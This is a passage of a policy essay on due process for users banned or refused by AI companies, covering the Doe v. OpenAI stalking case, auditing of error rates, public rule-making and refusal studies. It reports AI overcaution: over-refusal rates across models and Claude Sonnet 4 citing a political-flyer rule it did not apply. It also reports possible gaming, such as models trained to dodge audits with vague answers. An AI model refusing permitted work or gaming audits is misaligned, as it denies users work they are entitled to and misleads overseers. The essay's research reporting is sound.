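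Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. On April 8 the court dismissed the charges and released him, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026).

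Doe sued the next day and asked for an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep her ex-partner off its products, tell her if he tried to return, warn other possible victims and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected her other requests, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. The company said it had suspended him on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but this appears to conflict with its reply to Doe the previous November.

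On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by April 17 and to keep the account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). It is unclear what the court decided on May 6.

The user was not a party to the case, and the judge did not hear from him before issuing the order. But OpenAI's lawyers raised his rights. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law barring registered sex offenders from social media, and argued that excluding someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad. Law professor Eugene Volokh, whose assistant listened to the hearing, wrote in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that the judge apparently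 did not discuss those rights.

Volokh accepted that an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously unwell. But he doubted that a judge could impose one in a separate case without hearing the person affected. OpenAI could have banned the user on its own without raising a First Amendment problem, whereas the court was using state power. Oddly, the court restricted the man without hearing him despite being bound by due process, when even OpenAI, which is not bound by it, had taken his appeal.

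An emergency may justify that order if a hearing follows soon. California judges often issue temporary orders against alleged abusers in their absence, but the accused then receive notice and can normally contest the order within about three weeks. Locking the account until May 6 fits that timetable, provided someone invited the user to the hearing. Handing over his chat logs is harder to defend, because a later hearing could not undo the disclosure once Doe's lawyers had read them.

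### What the case shows about review

Critics of appeals can fairly point out that OpenAI had banned a man who went on to threaten someone, but let him back within a day. Doe also argues that the apology fed his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong. A rule against reconsidering bans for mass-casualty weapons would have kept him off that account.

However, the weapons flag may have been a mistake. Volokh guessed that "Fetal suffocation calculation" referred to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea deprive fetuses of oxygen, not to a plan to hurt anyone. If his earlier conversations were similar, a classifier could have mistaken medical delusions for a plot to kill large numbers of people. A reviewer who asked only whether he was building a weapon could then have correctly answered no and still restored a dangerous account. It would have been better to ask whether anything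 in the account, such as harassment, justified keeping him out. OpenAI's current review of flagged accounts is broader and closer to this approach.

The company's procedure also gave the victim no adequate role. Due process for users focuses on the person who loses access, but a fair decision may depend on someone else's evidence. Doe could identify the man, explain the reports and describe their effects. Letting her reopen the decision in November would have helped more than a faster or stricter appeal in August. OpenAI could have suspended the account on the day she wrote and heard the user's side afterward.

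The case is therefore weak evidence against careful review. OpenAI made two contradictory decisions in two days, explained neither, and then failed to connect them with later warnings. The case does support requiring a company to record why it restores someone's access after a serious accusation, and to reconsider that decision when new evidence arrives.

### Lawsuits and rules that are easy to defend

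As part of their negligence case, Doe's lawyers argued that OpenAI breached its duty of care when it "reinstated the User's access after its own systems determined he was dangerous" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*). Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer not described as involved in the case, told the Daily Journal that the human decision to restore access was "significantly harder to defend" than the AI's behavior (*Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*).

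A company that follows this advice will be reluctant to grant appeals, because it may face a suit over a death if it wrongly lets someone back, whereas it loses a subscription and risks a small claim if it wrongly keeps someone out. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and wrongful deaths, including 30 new ones over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. The company disputes its liability in such cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

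Critics of procedural duties fear that if banned users could sue, companies might replace judgment with rules whose violation is easy to prove in court, such as a fixed limit on flagged requests. Such rules would miss someone like Doe's former boyfriend, whose messages were alarming mainly when read together, and would also ban a novelist who asked about poisons five times.

Legislators can reduce this pressure by limiting what banned users can win. If a company that gives a bad explanation only has to give a proper one and decide again, it has little reason to distort its rules. Florida's statutory damages would give it a strong reason to do so. A low standard of proof, like the one in the German stadium order, also helps because it leaves room for judgment about a pattern of behavior.

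The experience of banks suggests that the greater danger comes from one-sided liability. American law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over reports of suspicious transactions, while regulators can fine them heavily for missing money laundering. Many banks have responded by dropping whole groups of customers who seem risky or expensive to check, such as money-transfer businesses and charities that work in war zones. They adopted these crude rules without any general duty to hear the customers first. AI companies that are liable only to the victims of dangerous users have a similar incentive to ban too many people, and a modest duty to explain and reconsider bans would give them some reason to ban fewer.

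## The view that oversight should target the system, not single decisions

A duty to explain and reconsider bans helps one user at a time. Some scholars who share the worry about private power think regulators should instead examine how a company designs, tests and corrects its whole system, because a company that makes millions of decisions a day will always get some wrong. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, made the best-known version of this argument when writing about social media.

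### Douek's argument

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) criticizes a common picture in which platforms write rules as legislators do and moderators apply them to posts as judges do. People who accept this picture naturally want to give users notice, reasons and appeals, but Douek thinks the result is "accountability theatre".

The argument begins with scale. Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, according to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of a draft of the article. That is nearly 1,800 a minute, and no organization could get them all right. For this reason, Douek had already concluded in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer.

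The errors also follow patterns, because a company sets up a filter once and applies it everywhere. Early in the pandemic, Facebook tried to block advertisements for masks and also blocked posts by volunteers who were making them. An appeal could restore one volunteer's post, but the filter would keep blocking others. To spare the volunteers, Facebook would have had to let through more advertisements, perhaps including some for counterfeit masks. Nobody at a hearing about one post has a reason to consider that trade-off.

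The mistakes that people appeal are not a representative sample of all mistakes. In an interview on *The Sunday Show* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek cited figures from the Oversight Board, the body that Facebook's owner, Meta, set up to review its moderation. For every appeal from someone who wanted another person's post removed, the Board received 20 from people who wanted their own posts restored. Douek saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People care more about their own posts, so a company that learned mainly from appeals would keep correcting one kind of error and neglect the other.

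Finally, the most important choices come before anyone posts anything. Engineers decide how sensitive a filter should be. Managers choose which outside fact-checkers to trust. Security teams remove whole networks of accounts because of how the accounts behave together, and decline to explain their methods for fear of helping attackers. A reviewer who looks at one deleted post cannot evaluate any of these choices. Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, makes the related argument that EU law's focus on individual rights cannot deal adequately with problems such as discriminatory moderation.

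Much of this applies to refusals by AI models. When Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026, the change probably helped more researchers than any appeal procedure could have. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks a million requests a day and one affected user in a thousand complains. Even if reviewers correct all thousand of those mistakes, 999,000 remain.

The argument for overseeing the system instead of single decisions is weaker for account bans. Bans are much rarer than refusals, the user loses more, and OpenAI and Anthropic already accept appeals against them. A ban can also depend on a fact about one person that no system-wide setting controls, such as who else has used their computer.

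### Procedure that leaves power alone

A more radical criticism is that procedure can protect a company's power by making that power look fair. *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) uses "procedural fetishism" for the belief that transparency and due process can restrain powerful institutions. It cites psychological research from the 1980s showing that people judge whether they were treated justly more by the procedure than by the outcome. A company can exploit this by offering a dignified appeal while keeping the disputed policy. The paper's main example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which it argues draws attention to individual decisions and away from the company's business practices.

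Abiri is much more hopeful about legal procedure but, in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), reports evidence that supports their concern. In a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This was also true of online censorship. If procedure can make people more willing to accept censorship, their acceptance of a chatbot company's appeals process does not show that the company's rules are good.

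Applied to Anthropic, the criticism would be that the company could give every banned user a perfectly fair hearing and still decide alone what Claude may discuss and which organizations get its least restricted model. Bednarz and Zalnieriute would rather break up and tax AI companies, prohibit some practices, or turn the companies into public utilities.

They are right that a hearing does not limit the content of a rule. But it can limit how a company uses its power, as the German rulings against Facebook in 2021 showed. They also don't endorse Douek's approach, because they count audits, impact assessments and documentation among the procedural fixes that distract people. If they are right about this, an audited company could be just as powerful as one that holds hearings.

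### Error rates, audits and public plans

Under the systemic approach, a regulator would first find out how often a company's system makes mistakes. Douek would have platforms disclose how their errors are distributed, to show where enforcement is weak. An AI company's error rate needs to be defined carefully, because the same system can look excellent or terrible depending on the denominator.

Let *F* be the number of permitted requests the system refuses, *A* the number of permitted requests it answers, and *T* the number of prohibited requests it refuses. An honest user's risk of a false refusal is *F* / (*F* + *A*). The share of refusals that are mistakes is *F* / (*F* + *T*).

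A system might receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and refuse 900 of those and 1 percent (9,990) of the rest. An honest user's risk of being refused would then be only 1 percent, but 92 percent of the refusals would be mistakes. The parties in *Mathews v. Eldridge* quoted very different reversal rates because they, too, used different denominators. A regulator should require both numbers, as well as the share of prohibited requests that the system misses, which is 10 percent here.

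A system can also treat one group badly while its average error rate stays low. If 95 percent of requests are in English with a false refusal rate of 1 percent, and 5 percent are in Swahili with a rate of 10 percent, the overall rate is below 1.5 percent. To find such gaps, an auditor could draw a random sample in each language and ask qualified speakers to judge every request under the company's own rules, without telling them what the system did. About 2,000 permitted requests per language would normally be enough to distinguish a rate of 2 percent from one of 4 percent.

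Companies usually don't know a user's ethnicity or religion, and few people would want them to ask. An auditor can instead send pairs of requests that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated occupation, and compare the answers. The same method would show whether Anthropic's account trust signals lead it to refuse a request from one user that it grants to another.

Audits of chatbots raise a privacy problem that audits of public posts mostly don't, because the auditor would read conversations that users thought were private. Using invented test requests avoids this, but a company can adjust its system to pass tests it has seen, so the auditor has to keep the tests secret and replace them often.

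Douek also wants companies to separate the people who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or lobbying, because reporting on Facebook had shown the latter interfering in enforcement decisions. At an AI company, this would mean that nobody in sales could get a large customer's account restored. The company would also publish a yearly plan explaining what its rules are for, how it will enforce them and what might go wrong. Regulators and the public could comment on the plan and later compare it with what the company did.

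These plans would cover failures to enforce the company's own rules, whereas the risk assessments in the EU's Digital Services Act also cover harms to society. Douek prefers the narrower duty partly because the First Amendment would probably prevent an American regulator from setting acceptable error rates for speech.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) doubts that such reforms would escape the theater that Douek complains about. Klonick, whose earlier study of platforms Douek criticizes, cites the management scholar Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation of a factory can lead workers to hide more of what they do. A company that must publish its rate of false refusals might likewise train its model to give vague answers that nobody counts as refusals. The auditor would need to judge whether the model's answers were useful as well as whether it answered.

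Douek would let an agency oversee the quality of moderation while admitting that people disagree about what quality is. Klonick also thinks it dangerous to let officials apply an undefined standard to the least visible part of speech governance. This is a good reason to limit an agency to checking whether the company measured its errors honestly and followed its own published rules.

### One rule change through notice and comment

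Error rates show how well a company applies its rules but not whether the rules are sensible. American agencies test their own rules through notice and comment, which they can skip in an emergency. An agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its final choice. If the final rule departs too far from the proposal, the agency must ask for comments again. A court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary.

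No American law requires AI companies to do this for a model specification, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes helps people plan poisonings, and it proposes a new rule that the model should not say what dose of a substance can kill a person unless the user has a verified medical or scientific account.

The company publishes the old and new wording side by side, along with the results of a test that ran both versions of the model on the same requests. Under the old rule, the model gave dangerous help on 40 of 1,000 harmful requests and refused 2 percent of permitted ones. Under the new rule, it gave dangerous help on 10 of the 1,000 and refused 9 percent of permitted requests. The company shows the test requests and classifier thresholds only to an independent auditor.

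During a 30-day comment period, a poison control center points out that parents ask about doses when a child has swallowed pills. A suicide prevention group supports the restriction. A toxicologist who works alone objects that only organizations can be verified. Crime novelists ask for an exception for fiction.

The company's revised rule lets the model say when an exposure is dangerous enough to need emergency care and discuss published toxicity data, but the model will not help anyone choose a lethal dose or conceal a poisoning. Individuals can apply for verification. The company rejects the novelists' exception and explains publicly that anyone can claim to be writing a novel. When the company repeats the test, the model gives dangerous help in response to 12 of 1,000 harmful requests, and false refusals fall to 3 percent. The rule takes effect a month later, and the company promises to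 review it after six months.

In this example, comments produced a better rule because outsiders knew about uses the company had overlooked. No individual appeal would have improved the rule before it took effect.

A specification also differs from a regulation in that changing its text may not change the model's behavior. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on sets of written principles followed some well and others poorly. A company should therefore publish test results for the trained model along with the new text, since users encounter the model's behavior rather than the wording.

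Ordinary people might comment usefully on such rules. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people who knew little about two AI bills what they would change. Most suggestions were questions about how the provisions would apply, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. The study was small and concerned legislation, but it suggests newcomers are good at finding vague wording. But the participants rarely opened the sources behind the AI's explanations, so a company that wanted informed comments would have to make its evidence easy to understand.

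### Who should write the rules

Notice and comment still leaves the decision to the company. American law denies individual hearings on general rules because the people affected have another protection. In *Bi-Metallic*, the Supreme Court told Denver's property owners that this protection was their power over the people who made the rule, meaning that they could vote. Users have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI, so if they are also denied hearings, they can only leave.

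Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, would give the public a say in the principles that govern AI. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is exercised rightfully, and argues that a company cannot earn it merely by publishing good principles. Anthropic's constitution makes the system as a whole easier to understand, but it comes from a private company addressing humanity in general, and no political community adopted it.

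Abiri proposes that each country adopt its own AI constitution in four stages. Schools and public campaigns would first teach people about the subject. Citizens would then contribute ideas through hearings and online consultations. Next, a smaller group of experts and representatives would draft the text in relative privacy, so that they could compromise. Finally, the public would ratify it by referendum or through an elected body. Developers of the most capable models would have to train them on the constitution, under threat of fines or in exchange for protection from liability. Independent auditors would check whether the models complied.

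Abiri also wants "AI courts" to hear complaints that a model has violated the constitution. Because companies can't retrain a model after every judgment, the rulings would accumulate as precedents for training later models. A toxicologist who won a case might therefore not benefit until the next model.

Abiri presents the scheme as a thought experiment and leaves two large problems open. Global companies may refuse to train a different model for each country, and an American version might be unconstitutional compelled speech. Another difficulty is that a majority might vote for rules that serve a minority badly, such as restrictions on discussing an unpopular religion.

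The companies have tried more modest forms of participation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared that model with one trained on the constitution Anthropic had written.

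The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused, so public input may have affected the kind of decision at issue here. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, citing the experiment.

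The public's principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. That could make them harder to put into practice. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that the models they trained followed negatively worded principles well but followed positively worded ones poorly.

For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to difficult requests and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found that the two mostly agreed. OpenAI staff turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and adopted some of them. They postponed a proposal to allow erotic content for adults and rejected one to allow political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass targeting.

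In both projects, the company chose the participants and the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Neither would satisfy Abiri, who thinks whoever adopts the rules must have a duty to either accept the public's proposals or justify departing from them. OpenAI came closer by giving reasons for what it rejected, but it did so voluntarily.

### What individual complaints add

Even a well-written rule that the public has ratified can be applied to the wrong person. Knowing that a company's error rate is only 1 percent doesn't help a user who was wrongly banned, and an audit that halves the rate next year won't restore their saved work. In June 2026, OpenAI restored wrongly suspended accounts en masse, which is the kind of systemic correction Douek favors. If complaints on OpenAI's forum are accurate, the restoration missed some users, who needed an individual procedure that worked.

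Individual review also has purposes beyond accuracy. A 2024 Verfassungsblog article takes a list of reasons for human involvement by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price and applies it to content moderation. The list includes correcting errors, justifying decisions, respecting the dignity of the people affected and making someone accountable. Douek doubts that giving users more process makes decisions more accurate, and the evidence may turn out to support her. A person accused of planning violence would still have good reason to want an answer from someone who had considered their side.

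Complaints can also expose faults that an audit would miss. If a defect affects one ban in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 bans has about an 82 percent chance of missing it, but the person it affects will notice immediately. The mistake that put Rahinah Ibrahim on the American no-fly list emerged only because she sued.

An Oversight Board case from 2022 supports both sides. A Meta employee mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to an image bank used to remove matching copies automatically. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 percent won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, according to Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*. The appeals corrected individual removals but left the cause in place, much as Douek would predict. But a complaint about one post led the Board to the faulty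 bank, and the Board then asked Meta to publish the error rates of such banks for each policy. This counts against the claim that reviewing single decisions must distract from the system.

Klonick accepts that individual appeals often come too late and offer users too little, but she rejects the choice between appeals and systemic reform because individual decisions are part of the system and understanding it requires looking at them. Abiri takes a similar position in a 2026 article, proposing that companies keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, so that the appeals improve the rules.

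Deciding individual appeals and checking random samples compete for reviewers' time. For refusals, sampling is usually the better use of that time, because a correction to the classifier helps everyone it blocks. For bans, a company needs both, and Douek's proposal for "aggregated claims" could combine them. A reviewer would examine all the adverse decisions of one type over a certain period, instead of deciding each appeal alone.

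In November 2026, a ChatGPT user said OpenAI had linked their account to a banned one they knew nothing about. If an appeal showed the link was false, OpenAI could check that month's other bans based on linked accounts for the same error and restore the accounts of other users it had misidentified, including those who had never appealed. A user whose account was linked to a banned one for an innocent reason would still need to explain the link to a reviewer.

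## Whether a refused or banned user can go elsewhere

Users have no vote on an AI company's rules, but they may be able to leave. If they can easily switch to another company, being refused or banned does little harm, much like being turned away from a shop when another is nearby. The harder it is to leave, the more the company's rules resemble a government's, and the stronger the case for notice and a hearing. German judges consider monopoly and structural advantage for much the same reason.

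A user depends on a company when few others supply a comparable service, when those others have similar rules, when switching is expensive, or when leaving means losing stored work or income. One of these conditions can be enough. Having ten suppliers to choose from doesn't help a user if they all refuse the same request. A writer who loses three years of drafts is harmed even if they can still use every other chatbot.

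### How many suppliers there are

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported a month later that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers in 2025, according to Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025). These figures are not market shares, because one person can use several assistants. A ChatGPT user can open a Gemini account the same day, whereas a household usually has a single electricity supplier.

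Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. That is a concentrated market but not a monopoly. Social networks are hard to leave because users' friends are on them, but a chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends use it.

The number of developers can overstate a user's choices, however. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers accessed ten models from six developers through two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. A business that buys models this way could lose several developers' models at once if Google or Microsoft closed its account. Many products also run on the same few models, so a programmer who switches coding tools may run into the same refusals.

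### How far behind the downloadable models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no supplier can ban them. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one therefore indicates how much a person would lose if every closed supplier excluded them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the top open-weight model on a general index of ability was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model, Fable 5.1, had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, and Kimi's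 was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4.

Open models used to lag much further behind. They took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry estimated it at six to seven months for Epoch AI in October 2026, when the best open model for such work was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

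All of these estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the secret ones are probably a better guide to how a model handles new work.

Even so, a person banned by every supplier of closed models could still use a model nearly as good as the best one on sale earlier in 2026. Someone planning a trip or drafting a letter would lose little, but the gap matters more to people whose competitors have the newer model.

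Almost no one can run the best open model at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill about 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Someone who wants to run a model on their own computer needs a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 analysis which found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

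Most people would rent the large model instead, and renting is cheap. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (word fragments) the user sends and $10 per million the model writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those rates, a programmer who sent 50 million tokens a month and received 5 million would pay $150. A company that rents out a model can also ban users, but other companies with enough hardware can offer the same weights, so no single company controls access to them.

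### Whether companies refuse the same requests

Whether a user whose request is refused can get help elsewhere depends more on whether suppliers have the same rules than on how many suppliers there are. Suppose four companies each refuse 20 percent of lawful requests on some subject. If their refusals are unrelated, a user who tries all four will fail 0.2⁴ of the time, or once in 625 requests. If they all refuse the same requests, the user will fail one time in five.

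Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, at the think tank The Future of Free Speech, sent the same 64 lawful but controversial requests to models from eight companies between August 26 and September 10, 2025. The subjects included transgender athletes, the origin of COVID-19 and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. Twenty-four of the requests asked for the arguments behind a position, and forty asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the share of requests each model accepted and, where available, results from a smaller test in February 2024.

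| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All, 2025 | Company's model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
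| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

Grok 4 accepted every request, so a user refused by any other model could have got an answer from it. The American and French models also supplied every set of arguments, so when they refused, they withheld a ready-made post but not the ideas in it. The individual percentages are rough because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues submitted each request only once per model and only in English. The companies have since replaced these models.

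In March 2026, the Oversight Board's researchers found similar variety in 13,524 responses to requests about governments and leaders in ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 percent of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about places that tolerate political criticism, and 59 percent of those about places that punish it. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0 and 30 percent, respectively, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. A user could therefore find a model that would comply, although most of the models were more likely to refuse requests to criticize the same governments.

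A misleading refusal may discourage users from trying another assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the ground that it did not make such flyers about political figures from any country, but it produced every flyer the researchers requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. A user who believed the stated rule might assume that other assistants had the same one.

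Refusals were much more uniform when the subject was violence. The ten models refused 94 percent of requests to justify or satirize violence against authorities in the more permissive places, and 92 percent in the others. With averages that high, only about one model could have complied often. Some of these requests were for satirical limericks, which would often be lawful in the United States. A writer who wanted one may have had almost nowhere else to go.

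By contrast, a scientist whom one company refuses, such as a toxicologist, has good reason to try another. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three, with the same task but different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. The share of outright refusals ranged from 0.1 percent for one model to 94.6 percent for another. The company predicted refusals, but its home country did not. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others, although the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic has since loosened some of its biology safeguards, so the difference may have shrunk.

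Some of those alternatives exist because a supplier is careless. Three of the 19 models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 requests that Weidener and colleagues thought every model should decline. In another test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It would be odd for a government to excuse careful companies from explaining their refusals because a careless one will answer. If the government instead required every company to block the same requests, users would lose their alternatives, and the toxicologist's complaint would be partly against the state, which made the rule.

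Competition seems to reduce refusals. Anthropic's acceptance rate in the Future of Free Speech tests doubled in a year and a half, and Weidener and colleagues observe that the leading companies now openly compete to have fewer false refusals. But competition protects banned users much less, because a company that refuses too much loses customers it wants to keep, while it has already decided it doesn't want the users it bans. It will worry about mistaken bans only if they frighten its other customers.

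### What a user leaves behind

Opening an account with a competitor takes minutes, so for most people the main loss from a ban is the data in the old account. Anthropic generally lets banned users export their data, and EU data protection law gives people a right to a portable copy of personal data they have provided. An export keeps the text of old conversations, but the user may have to rebuild custom assistants and teach the new model their preferences again. If the company withholds the export, a competitor cannot restore the lost data.

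Software developers can easily connect to another model. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro with a command that works with any service accepting requests in OpenAI's format, and had to supply little more than a web address, an access key and the model's name. If connecting were all that switching required, many developers could change suppliers in an afternoon.

Developers who switch models also have to check that their product still works. When Weidener and colleagues reworded the general instructions given to five models, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by between 27 and 87 points for the other three. Instructions that suit one model may fail badly on another. When each step of an automated task depends on the last, a single unexpected refusal can halt the whole task. A developer banned without warning has to test a replacement while customers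 wait, whereas a month's notice would allow testing while the old model is still running.

### Whether a ban follows the user

All of this assumes that a person banned by one company can still sign up with another. People on social media sometimes claim, without good evidence, that AI companies share lists of banned users, but no company is known to have confirmed it.

Other industries show that such lists are feasible. Mastercard maintains a database of merchants that payment processors have dropped for reasons such as fraud. Processors check it before accepting a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years, so one processor's mistake can keep a business from taking cards anywhere. Technology companies exchange clues, such as email addresses linked to child sexual abuse, through a narrower arrangement called Lantern. Each company investigates for itself, so a clue does not automatically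 lead to a ban.

A shared list of banned AI users would greatly strengthen the case for due process. A banned user would be in the position of the Bayern Munich fan, and each mistaken ban would do more harm because the user could no longer limit the damage by switching to another provider.

Companies can have a similar effect without sharing the names of banned users. Anthropic reportedly banned users in Russia and Hong Kong in October 2026, and OpenAI has long left both places off its list of supported countries. Users there can still turn to Chinese or downloadable models, but the American companies' parallel rules close off much of the market to them.

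### Three users with different losses

A casual chatbot user who is refused one answer is not meaningfully dependent on the chatbot. They can rephrase the question, ask another assistant or search the web, and the studies suggest that one of these will usually work if the request is lawful and not about violence. A ban harms the same person more, but mainly because they lose access to their saved conversations. The dependence argument therefore supports a right to retrieve those conversations, but gives little support to a right to remain a customer.

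A developer whose business runs on one company's models has more at stake, because it may lose income every hour it is offline. It depends on that company until it can switch, which may take days for a simple product and months for one built around a particular model's behavior. The argument from dependence therefore applies much more strongly to sudden bans than to the company's freedom to end the relationship eventually. The company can reply that a prudent business keeps a second supplier ready. That is a fair reply to a large firm, but a two-person start-up may not have time to test everything on two companies' models.

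The security researcher who needs the strongest model has the best claim. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start over attackers, but it also gave them one over researchers it had not selected. An independent consultant without access could have lost clients to a firm that had it.

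Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already made the dispute about who should have access moot. By September, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, accepted that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and could help defenders as well as attackers. This weakens the researcher's claim to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic has since released stronger models, and if Barry is right about the lag, a researcher who relies on open models will stay about half a year behind.

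The researcher may also get help from a competitor, since OpenAI runs its own access program for security specialists. If Anthropic rejects the researcher but OpenAI accepts them, they lose little unless Anthropic's model is clearly better at the work. If both reject them, they depend on the two companies' decisions until open models catch up. An appeal that takes six months is nearly worthless in that case, because by then anyone can download a model about as good as the one the researcher was denied.

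## Whether notice, reasons and appeals correct mistakes

Supporters of due process expect notice, reasons and an appeal to help an AI company notice and reverse its mistakes, such as wrongly cutting off a user who depends on it. Douek doubts that more process for individual users makes decisions more accurate. AI companies have published only a few figures relevant to this disagreement. Social media companies have published far more, largely because the EU's DSA requires it, and researchers have studied how social media users react to explanations.

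### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the most direct figures. From January to June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table adds totals from the page's February 2025 and August 2025 editions and from the edition covering late 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
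|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
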